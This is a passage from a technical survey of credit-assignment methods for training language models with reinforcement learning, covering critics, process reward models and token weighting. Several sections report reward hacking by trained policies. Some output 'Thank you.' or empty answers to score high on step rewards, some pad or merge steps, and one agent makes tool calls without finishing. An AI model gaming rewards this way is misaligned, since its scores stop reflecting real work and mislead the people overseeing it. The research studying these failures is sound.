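Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with standard PPO and found that its answers soon became much shorter and less accurate. They traced the collapse to the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers and tends to score incomplete ones lower. The critic's predictions then rise as the answer proceeds, even if the chance of success stays the same, so early tokens get undeserved positive credit.

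The critic's bias probably does harm through choices that end the answer sooner. A bias that depended only on position would act like a baseline and cancel on average. Suppose the critic predicts 0.1 partway through an answer that has a 50% chance of success whether the policy finishes now or continues. Finishing gives an average reward of 0.5, which is 0.4 above the prediction, so it gets an average credit of +0.4. Continuing leaves the prediction near 0.1 and gets almost no credit, so the policy learns to finish early.

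### The 2025 repairs

VC-PPO, the method of Yuan and colleagues, makes two changes. The first, value pretraining, initially keeps the policy fixed and trains the critic to predict the final rewards of the policy's answers. The second is to use separate lambdas for the critic and the policy. The critic trains with $\lambda = 1$, so the target for every prefix is $R$, while the policy uses a lower $\lambda$. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

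| Method | $\lambda$ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no critic | 35.8% |
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

Even a decay factor of 0.99 per token gives the reward a weight of only 0.00004 1,000 tokens away, so the pretrained critic seems to have supplied useful credit to early tokens. Less noise may also have helped.

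The ablation of separate lambdas is hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues report 29.4% for a run without them, and its other scores nearly match the last row of the table. That run probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, it shows that the policy benefits from a lower $\lambda$ but doesn't test a critic trained with $\lambda = 0.95$. Their claim that any value function can be combined with a lower $\lambda$ without adding bias is true of the baseline term but not of the later predictions.

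The number of value pretraining steps also needs tuning. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150 steps.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer length $T$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

With their $\alpha$ of 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The reward's weight 100 tokens from the end is 0.006 in the 400-token answer and 0.82 in the 10,000-token one. At the first token, the weight is still only about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or two billionths, at any length. The formula thus spreads credit over about 5% of the answer, whatever its length, but early tokens still depend on the critic.

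The full VAPO method scored 60% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 50% for DAPO and 5% for plain PPO. Removing value pretraining lowered the score to 11%, removing separate lambdas to 33%, and removing the length-dependent $\lambda$ to 45%. Removing any one of VAPO's four other changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain over PPO, so the changes depend on one another and the drop from removing one doesn't measure its separate contribution.

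*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports trouble reproducing the result and notes that VAPO's code is not public. The paper's reimplementation of VAPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved quickly but stalled after about 200 steps, as the policy's choices became too uniform. Keeping only the length-dependent $\lambda$ worked better.

A simpler fix is to set $\lambda$ to 1 for both networks. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero achieved large gains with this setting and otherwise plain PPO. Yue and colleagues consider its performance only comparable to that of critic-free methods.

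### Critics for long agent tasks

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) explains that critics lost popularity because accurate ones are difficult to train and require a lot of computation. It proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value, which brings back some of the computation needed to generate text. *SPPO* (2026) instead predicts a value only for the prompt. This allows training with one answer per prompt but does not assign credit to individual tokens.

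Long agent tasks provide a stronger reason to use a critic, because every extra attempt takes a lot of compute. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal for up to 300 turns or more. They used PPO with a critic as large as the policy and $\lambda = 1$, which needed only one attempt per task, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. GRPO can't compute advantages for a task until the slowest attempt at it finishes. Their GRPO run scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, but the PPO run lasted about 110 steps, so the comparison doesn't show what GRPO would have scored with longer training.

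They first trained the critic for one pass over a separate set of about 14,600 tasks. They evaluated it by explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for. Explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86, while an earlier critic without this preparation started at −33.6. A negative value means that subtracting the predictions from the rewards adds noise. The earlier run also used different tasks and a pass-or-fail reward instead of a count of passed tests, so the preparation may not explain the whole difference.

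How much a critic helps also depends on the number of answers per update, since a larger batch averages out noise but not bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate how closely an update from $B$ answers follows the true gradient as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the alignment of the average update with the true gradient (1 is perfect) and $\nu$ measures noise. Take a critic with $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and a method without a critic with $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. At 100 answers per update, the critic is ahead by 0.57 to 0.30. At 10,000, it is behind by 0.80 to 0.95.

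Their training runs mostly followed this pattern. On terminal tasks of up to 65,536 tokens, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update and tied with it at 2,048. These were single runs, and the critics had access to the grading tests. The runs also used $\alpha$ values of 0.5 and 1.5, which leave the first token 14% and 51% of the reward's weight, respectively. In mathematics, PPO with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 did worse than GRPO with 1,024 or more answers per update. At equal compute, the critic helped only on small compute budgets.

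### Tracking value in log-odds

A critic can predict an answer's overall chance of success fairly well and still miss the steps that change it. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a PPO critic's predictions with values estimated from 128 sampled continuations at each of nine positions per answer. The predictions moved in the same direction as the sampled values 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one answer, the false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the sampled value by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

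Their alternative uses Bayes' rule. With a reward of 0 or 1, each token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid \text{failure})}$$

Both probabilities are for the next token after the same prefix, given the answer's final outcome. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token and converts the running sum of these numbers into a value. It trains only on final rewards.

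An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 45.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks with TPPO's critic, compared with 37.5% for PPO, 37.6% for VAPO and 38.5% for GRPO. Better tracking of single steps may not be the main cause of this gain. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted the correct direction 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard critic. TPPO's predictions also stay between 0 and 1, whereas a standard critic can predict impossible values outside that range. With $\lambda = 1$, such a prediction can give a correct answer a negative advantage. Restricting the standard critic to the same range helped, but less than TPPO did.

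### OPPO's recursive estimate

OPPO uses the same identity without training a critic. Li and colleagues compute the probability of each generated token twice with the current policy, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that also states the correct final answer. The ratio $r_t$ of the second probability to the first updates the value:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = r_t\,\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}$$

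If $k$ of the $G$ answers in the group are right, the starting value is $(k+1)/(G+2)$. The method limits $\log r_t$ to between −3 and 3, so no token can change the odds by more than a factor of about 20.

For example, if four of eight answers are right, the value starts at 0.5. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the prompt includes the answer triples the odds. The value becomes 0.75, and the token earns +0.25. At a value of 0.95, the same ratio would earn only +0.03. For small changes, the credit is roughly $V_t(1-V_t)\log r_t$, so it shrinks once the outcome seems settled. (Its sign in training still comes from the verdict.)

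The update uses two approximations. First, it uses a prompt containing the answer in place of conditioning on eventual success, but including the answer can also raise the probability of tokens that merely resemble it. Second, it uses the token's ordinary probability in place of its probability given failure, but the ordinary probability averages over successes and failures.

This second substitution makes the changes too small. If $r_t$ were accurate, Bayes' rule would give $V_{t+1} = r_t V_t$. At a value of 0.2 and a ratio of 3, the new value should be 0.6, but OPPO's update gives 0.43. The update also lowers estimates on average. If two equally likely tokens have ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 at a value of 0.5, the new values should average 0.5, but OPPO's average 0.495, and such losses accumulate over a long answer. With inaccurate ratios, however, the simple product can exceed 1.

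| Method (4-billion-parameter Qwen3) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 46.4% | 12.4 s |
| OPPO, policy computes the ratios | 76.0% | 49.5% | 16.8 s |
| OPPO, 32-billion-parameter model computes them | 77.4% | 51.3% | 24.2 s |

The second row's AIME score fell to 46.8% without the running value, which therefore accounts for most of the gain on that test. The absolute scores are less certain, because another table, for a model labeled only as Qwen3-4B, lists 26.7% for GRPO and 31.7% for OPPO on the same test.

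### Checking a critic

The trainer can check the critic's calibration without generating extra text by recording its predictions at fixed points, such as 10%, 50% and 90% of each answer, and comparing them with the final verdicts. If the critic is well calibrated, about 70% of prefixes with a predicted value near 0.7 should lead to right answers. Separate results for each position matter because a critic initialized from a reward model may be accurate near the end of an answer but predict values that are far too low at the start.

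Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful token credit. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts the correct rate for each problem at every position in the answer is perfectly calibrated and has an explained variance of 0.64, yet all its temporal differences before the last token are zero. To give useful token credit, a critic therefore has to predict outcomes better than the prompt's pass rate does, not just better than a constant.

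The same problem affects the evidence for OPPO's values. Li and colleagues report a Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, of 0.071 a quarter of the way through an answer and 0.042 at the end. A perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25, although they describe zero as perfect calibration. The score also falls as outcomes become easier to predict, and part of the values' accuracy comes from the group's pass rate.

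To test credit within an answer, the trainer has to sample continuations for a subset of answers. The check in *TPPO* used about 590,000 continuations per checkpoint for each method. A smaller check could cut each of 100 answers at two points and sample 128 continuations from each point, or 25,600 in total. The difference between two sampled values then has a standard error of up to 0.06, so only changes larger than about 0.12 fairly test whether the critic's values move in the right direction. The trainer should repeat the check during the run because the critic must be updated as the policy changes.

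Improving the critic's score may not raise the reward. In smaller runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues doubled the critic's learning rate, and its explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11 while the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and their tests were limiting the policy's reward. However, the critic was still too inaccurate to show what accurate values would have achieved.

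## Using step scores from a process reward model

A critic predicts how well the current policy will do, so the trainer has to keep updating the critic during the run. A process reward model also scores unfinished answers, but developers usually train it beforehand and leave it fixed. The effect of its scores depends on what it learned to predict and on how the trainer combines them into a return, the number that multiplies a token's gradient before any baseline is subtracted.

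### What the score estimates

The usual process reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a score $q_k$ between 0 and 1 at the end of step $k$. If $c_k$ is the step's label, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[c_k \log q_k + (1-c_k)\log(1-q_k)\big]$$

With a label of 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

People can provide the labels. For the dataset PRM800K, annotators judged each step of many solutions to MATH problems, so a model trained on it estimates whether a step is correct. Such labels are expensive, and Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong.

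Labels from sampled continuations are cheaper. In the dataset Math-Shepherd, a step's label depends on whether continuations from that point succeed, so the score estimates the value of the prefix and is subject to sampling error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer continuations because it uses binary search to find the first error. This takes about four checks in a 16-step answer. A third possible target is the change in value, which is the ideal credit and which some papers call progress.

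The table shows these targets for the middle of the six-step wrong answer.

| Step | Correct so far? | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. sets up the right equation | yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3. copies the equation out | yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4. makes a multiplication slip | no | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 5. writes "so" | no | 0.2 | 0 |

Copying out the equation earns full marks for correctness and a high value, but no progress.

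A model trained on values can be poor at finding mistakes. According to *SPRM* (2026), the Math-Shepherd model recognized 88.7% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems but located the first error in only 33.1% of the faulty ones. One likely reason is that on easy problems, continuations often recover from a mistake, so the value stays high. *SPRM* instead trains on estimates of each step's marginal contribution and uses a label only if a second estimate agrees on its sign. Its error-detection score averages 60.0 over four datasets, compared with 31.9 for Math-Shepherd.

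A step scorer can also learn from final verdicts alone. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that an answer is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Their model predicts the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error, and training fits a weighted average of these predictions to the verdict on the whole answer:

$$\sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

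For predictions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.52 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.90 with $\alpha = 0.1$, so a small $\alpha$ approximates the maximum. Using the maximum directly failed because the last prefix contains the whole answer, and the model learned to judge only that prefix. The main analysis leaves out self-correction, which is common in long reasoning. The experiments tested the scorer on locating errors and choosing among finished answers, not on training a policy.

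### From scores to returns

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the standard objective for step rewards as their expected sum over all steps. The table compares the sum with three alternatives for an answer of $n$ steps. The last two columns give the first step's return in an answer with twenty bland steps scoring 0.1 each and in one with five useful steps scoring 0.3 each. The score before the first step, $q_0$, is 0.

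| Rule | Return of step $k$ | Twenty bland steps | Five useful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $q_k + q_{k+1} + \dots + q_n$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | lowest score of the answer, or 0 after the worst step | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Difference | $q_n - q_{k-1}$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Potential-based shaping | $R - \Phi_{k-1}$ | $R - \Phi_0$ | $R - \Phi_0$ |

The bland answer gets the higher sum, and each additional bland step adds 0.1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that step rewards are more vulnerable than outcome rewards to this kind of padding with verbose, empty steps.

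When the return is the minimum of the step scores, padding can't raise it. But an additional step can lower it, so training favors writing few steps and avoiding risks, and noise in the scores strengthens this effect.

The difference rule rewards each step by the change in score since the previous step, so a run of bland steps with equal scores adds no reward after the first. The total is the last score minus the first, so a policy can still get a high total by ending on text that the reward model overrates.

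Potential-based shaping keeps the verifier's reward $R$ and adds the change in a potential $\Phi$, a number assigned to each prefix, such as the model's score. The trainer sets the potential of every finished answer to zero. The additions then telescope:

$$R + \sum_{k=1}^{n}(\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}) = R + \Phi_n - \Phi_0 = R - \Phi_0$$

Shaping changes the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, because $\Phi_0$ depends only on the prompt. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore stays the same, however wrong the potentials are.

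From step $k$ onward, the additions sum to $-\Phi_{k-1}$, so the potential acts only as a baseline. Like a critic with $\lambda = 1$, it can reduce noise but adds no information about which steps were good. To get finer credit, the trainer has to give up the guarantee and leave out part of the sum, for example by using only the step's own difference. Errors in the scores can then bias the gradient.

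### PURE: training on the worst step

People who use a process reward model to choose among finished answers often rank the answers by their lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the same idea to training in a method called PURE. It transforms each score and then sums as usual:

$$q_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-q_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-q_j/T}}\;q_k$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. The step scores can be negative. The table shows a four-step example with the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$.

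| Step score | Return with the sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When the return is the sum of step scores, even the wrong step gets a positive return, because a well-scored step follows it. PURE penalizes every step up to and including the mistake, so it also penalizes the two good steps before it, as uniform credit would.

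Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight answers per problem. Each model had three versions. The first learned from step scores alone, the second from a verifier alone, and the third from step scores on every problem and the verifier on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

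| Policy | Untrained | Step scores | Verifier | Step scores and 10% verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later in training. Step scores alone matched the verifier. On MATH-500, the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the verifier run's accuracy. That comparison leaves out the human labels used to train the process reward model, which cover problems from the same dataset, and the computation needed to score every step.

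Replacing the minimum of the step scores with their sum made training collapse at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had a verifier. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. This is strong evidence against summing raw scores, but it doesn't show that the minimum is the best replacement, because Cheng and colleagues did not test score differences or reward shaping.

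For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined rewards beat the verifier alone by five points, almost entirely because of one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with both rewards and 60.0% with the verifier alone. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy averaged 46.0% with both rewards and 45.3% with the verifier alone. The smaller leads for the other two policies don't depend on AMC23, so combining the rewards probably helps.

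The choice of temperature has weaker support. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, $T = 0.1$ scored 45.6%, while 0.01 and 1 both scored 42.8%. Cheng and colleagues say this test used both rewards, but all five benchmark scores for $T = 0.1$ are identical to those they list for step scores alone, so the comparison may mix runs that used both rewards with one that used only step scores.

### Three ways to exploit the step scores

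When the step scores were summed, policies learned to think about a problem without solving it. In one wrong answer, the first three steps planned the solution and the next six carried it out. The planning steps had high scores, so the update made them more probable and the incorrect solution steps less probable. One policy eventually responded to a trigonometry problem with seven headings about which identities to use and never calculated anything.

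Another policy learned to write its whole answer as a single step by leaving out the double line breaks that separate steps. The baseline caused this. An early version of PURE took the average step reward of the other answers and subtracted it once for every remaining step. Suppose this average is 0.05 and two answers both have a lowest score of 0.4. The opening tokens of a two-step answer get $0.4 - 0.1 = +0.3$, while those of a ten-step answer get $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. A baseline is harmless only if it doesn't depend on what the policy writes next, but this one depended on the number of remaining steps. The final version subtracts the same amount from every token of an answer, computed from the other answers and the maximum length.

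In the most common exploit, policies wrote no solution and instead output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what comes after it, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not a solution follows. The exploit appeared in every run that used only step scores, in one case at training step 270. Adding the verifier's verdicts on a tenth of the problems prevented it, although one run that combined verdicts with doubled step scores later collapsed when the verifier began to accept long, repetitive answers.

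### Measuring progress with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure progress. In their example, a search that keeps only the prefixes with the highest values retains a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raised it by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a better prefix.

Adding the policy's own progress to the outcome reward changes only the size of the update. If a step's advantage under the policy is $A$ and the trainer adds $\alpha A$, the total is $(1+\alpha)A$. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a second policy, the prover.

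The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. For example, suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2, and the prover is the same policy with $K$ attempts, succeeding if any of them is correct. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step scores +0.25 instead of +0.1. With 64 attempts, the prover nearly always succeeds with or without the step, so the step scores only 0.001. Even a prover weaker than the policy can help if it distinguishes between steps that the policy can't.

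The gradient for each step uses the policy's own value after the step plus $\alpha$ times the prover's progress on that step, but leaves out the prover's progress on later steps. If later progress were included, the sum would telescope as in shaping, and the prover would add only a baseline. Leaving it out lets the prover change what the policy learns, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

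Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 40% after step B. The prover succeeds 20% of the time after A, 80% after B and 50% before either step. With $\alpha = 1$, step A scores $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$ and step B scores $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, so training favors B. Favoring B helps if the policy can learn to continue from B as well as the prover does, and hurts if it can't.

In practice, a trained model predicts the prover's progress. Setlur and colleagues tested the approach on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with training on an outcome reward model, it needed five to six times fewer samples and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had raised accuracy by only 1% to 2%. Generating the continuations used to train the progress model takes additional compute.

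### Implicit rewards and PRIME

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) obtains token rewards from outcome labels by defining the score of an answer as a log-probability ratio. A language model $\pi_\phi$ serves as the reward model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

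Training fits only the total to the verdict, for example with a cross-entropy loss. Each term in that total then serves as one token's reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token whose probability is 0.4 under the reward model and 0.2 under the reference model receives a reward of $0.1 \ln(0.4/0.2) \approx +0.07$.

These terms have a meaning even though no label refers to them. Both models assign probabilities that sum to one, so the ratio for a prefix equals the average ratio of the complete answers that the reference model would write from it. If $S(y)$ is the score of a complete answer, the sum of the token rewards up to position $t$ is therefore

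$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{S(y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

This is a value that gives extra weight to the best continuations. Each token reward is the change in that value, so it measures progress with the reference model as the prover. The quality of the estimate still depends on how well the reward model fits the verdicts.

In tests on MATH, adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the outcome labels did not improve results further. Adding more answers per problem helped more than adding more problems.

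PRIME uses these implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Wang and colleagues, PRIME updates the reward model during training, using the verifier's verdicts on the same batch that trains the policy. This helps because fixed process reward models lose accuracy as the policy's answers change. But PRIME needs a verdict on every answer, while PURE can train mostly on problems without a known solution.

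Cheng and colleagues list an average of 48.9% for a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with PRIME. Their own runs averaged 48.3% with a verifier alone and 49.3% with step scores alone. The training data differed, so these averages don't show which method is better.

### High scores for wrong answers

A policy trained on step scores without a verifier can raise those scores while learning almost nothing. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, which estimates the chance of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

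To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounts for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but the policy's accuracy was too low for much of it to reflect correct reasoning.

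A second run used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model trained to find the first wrong step, with the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is high, as with "Thank you." in PURE's runs. Gupta and Joshi point out that this reward model had resisted a direct search for token sequences that would inflate its score. The experiment is a harsh test because the policy could solve hardly any of these problems to begin with, but it shows how easily rewards can rise without accuracy.

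In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) also tested step scores as an outcome reward, this time by multiplying them. This penalizes long answers, because twenty steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.36, while five give 0.77. They then tried a gate that takes the reward from the verifier whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and from the step scores only when every answer is wrong. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

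| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier (GRPO) | 71.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate: returns for each step, with the gate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

The gate prevents nearly all the damage, and separate returns for each step add about one point. The paper's headline gain of 20% over GRPO averages the relative gains on individual benchmarks, and much of it comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the product did little harm (40.9% versus 42.0% for GRPO), and VeriGate reached 43.6%.

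VeriGate computes each step's return by summing the remaining scores, so it keeps some of the problems of summing. In a five-step answer with a score of 0.8 at every step, the returns fall from 4.0 to 0.8. If the other answers in the group are similar, the first step gets a positive advantage and the last a negative one, although both steps have the same score. Returns also change if a policy learns a style that raises every step score by 0.1, because each return then rises by 0.1 times the number of remaining steps. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the returns of a group has no effect, but this increase varies by step. The gate limits the harm to groups without a right answer, but 45.6% of MATH problems had such groups before training.

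Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome models for choosing among finished answers, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Policies exploited Cheng and colleagues' model even though it slightly exceeded the best published score on a standard error-detection test, so accuracy in finding errors doesn't guarantee that a model will work well in reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should instead evaluate these models by their effect on the policy. It proposes training them to rank steps correctly, which makes the exact label of each step less important.

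### Phasing the step scores out

Step scores may be most useful early in training, before the policy has learned to exploit them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this with an agent that edits movie trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks of four types. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn, and each turn's advantage was

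$$A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_p\,A^{\text{process}}$$

The process term compares the turn's score with scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task. One run kept the weight $\lambda_p$ at 0.5. Another kept it at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, reduced it to zero by update 30 and then used only the outcome reward. The table gives validation scores from 0 to 1, averaged over four evaluations. "Cut off" is the share of attempts that ran out of budget.

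| Training | Selecting shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All four task types | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| decaying process weight | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more images and made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for the agent trained only on outcomes, but it often failed to deliver a result. Each inspection may have received a good score from the process reward model, and the process term doesn't reward finishing. The agent's score for selecting shots was about the same as the score for choosing every available shot (0.478).

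The decaying weight prevented most of this. Its advantage over the outcome reward alone came mainly from the fine cut, the longest task, which took the untrained agent an average of 87 turns. On the other three task types, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.568 and 0.559. The scoring model rated 17% of turns in the untrained agent's fine cuts as good and 36% as bad, compared with only 9% rated bad in shot selection. Turn scores can help more on a task where a single attempt mixes good and bad turns.

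Zhao and colleagues chose the decay period after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so another task would need its own schedule. The fine-cut result comes from only 26 validation tasks, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned the entire score. A different model from the same family scored the turns, so the two may share some preferences.

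## Weighting tokens by the model's own predictions

A process reward model adds a second network and a second source of error. A cheaper group of methods keeps the verdict on the finished answer and spreads the resulting advantage unevenly over the tokens. The weights mostly come from quantities that the policy already computes or that a few extra passes over the answer provide. In the general form, token $t$ of answer $i$ gets

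$$A_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,A_i, \qquad w_{i,t} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_{i,t} = 1$$

To turn any non-negative score into weights with a mean of one, the trainer divides each token's score by the answer's average score. With raw scores, an answer's total weight would depend on both its length and its average score. Suppose the scores average 0.2 in answer A (200 tokens) and 0.4 in answer D (1,200 tokens). If the trainer averages the loss over all tokens, D has 12 times A's total weight with raw scores, but six times with the normalized weights. After normalization, the effect of length depends only on the loss aggregation rule. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) instead makes each answer's weights add up to one, which gives every answer the same total weight, as GRPO's mean per answer does.

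Since the weights can't be negative, the verdict on the answer still determines whether its tokens are rewarded or penalized. In the six-step wrong answer, a weight can shrink the penalty on the correct equation in step 2, but it can't turn the penalty into credit.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

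Entropy is zero when the policy is certain. As with SPO's cuts, the idea is that an answer can change course only where the policy had more than one plausible next token. As *ERPO* (2026) describes it, the 80/20 mask trains only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Ranking tokens across a batch can shift credit between answers. In the four-answer group, 20% of the tokens is 480, and if the policy was least certain in answer D, all 480 could come from there, which would leave the right answers out of the update.

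Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, rank tokens within each answer and study what this ranking shows about credit. They define a position's forking value as the variance of the success probability over the policy's possible next tokens, which equals the average squared ideal credit at that position. The forking value is the product of $C = 1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, and $\kappa$, half the average squared difference in success probability between two draws that differ. If the policy is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, one leading to success 80% of the time and the other 20%, then $C$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.18 and the forking value is 0.09.

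The policy's output gives $C$ directly, but estimating $\kappa$ requires sampled continuations. On Qwen3-8B-Base, $C$ fell exponentially from the highest-entropy tokens to the lowest, while $\kappa$ stayed roughly flat apart from a sixfold peak in the top 0.25% of tokens. Entropy is therefore a fair guide to average importance in this model. It is less useful for single tokens, because an even choice between "so" and "therefore" has high entropy but no consequence.

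CreditFilter gives a token the weight $2^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is the token's entropy rank divided by the answer's length. For right answers, $\lambda = 0.10$, so the weight halves with every tenth of the ranking until it reaches a floor of 0.1. For wrong answers, $\lambda = 0.14$ and there is no floor. The weights average about 0.2 for both right and wrong answers, and the optimizer largely cancels this common factor.

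Over three seeds, CreditFilter beat DAPO by 7.7 points on MATH-500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. Besides weighting tokens, the method reduces positive advantages on problems that the policy usually solves, and removing that reduction lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. CreditFilter trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps, but it still beat DAPO when Zhao and colleagues matched the number of training tokens.

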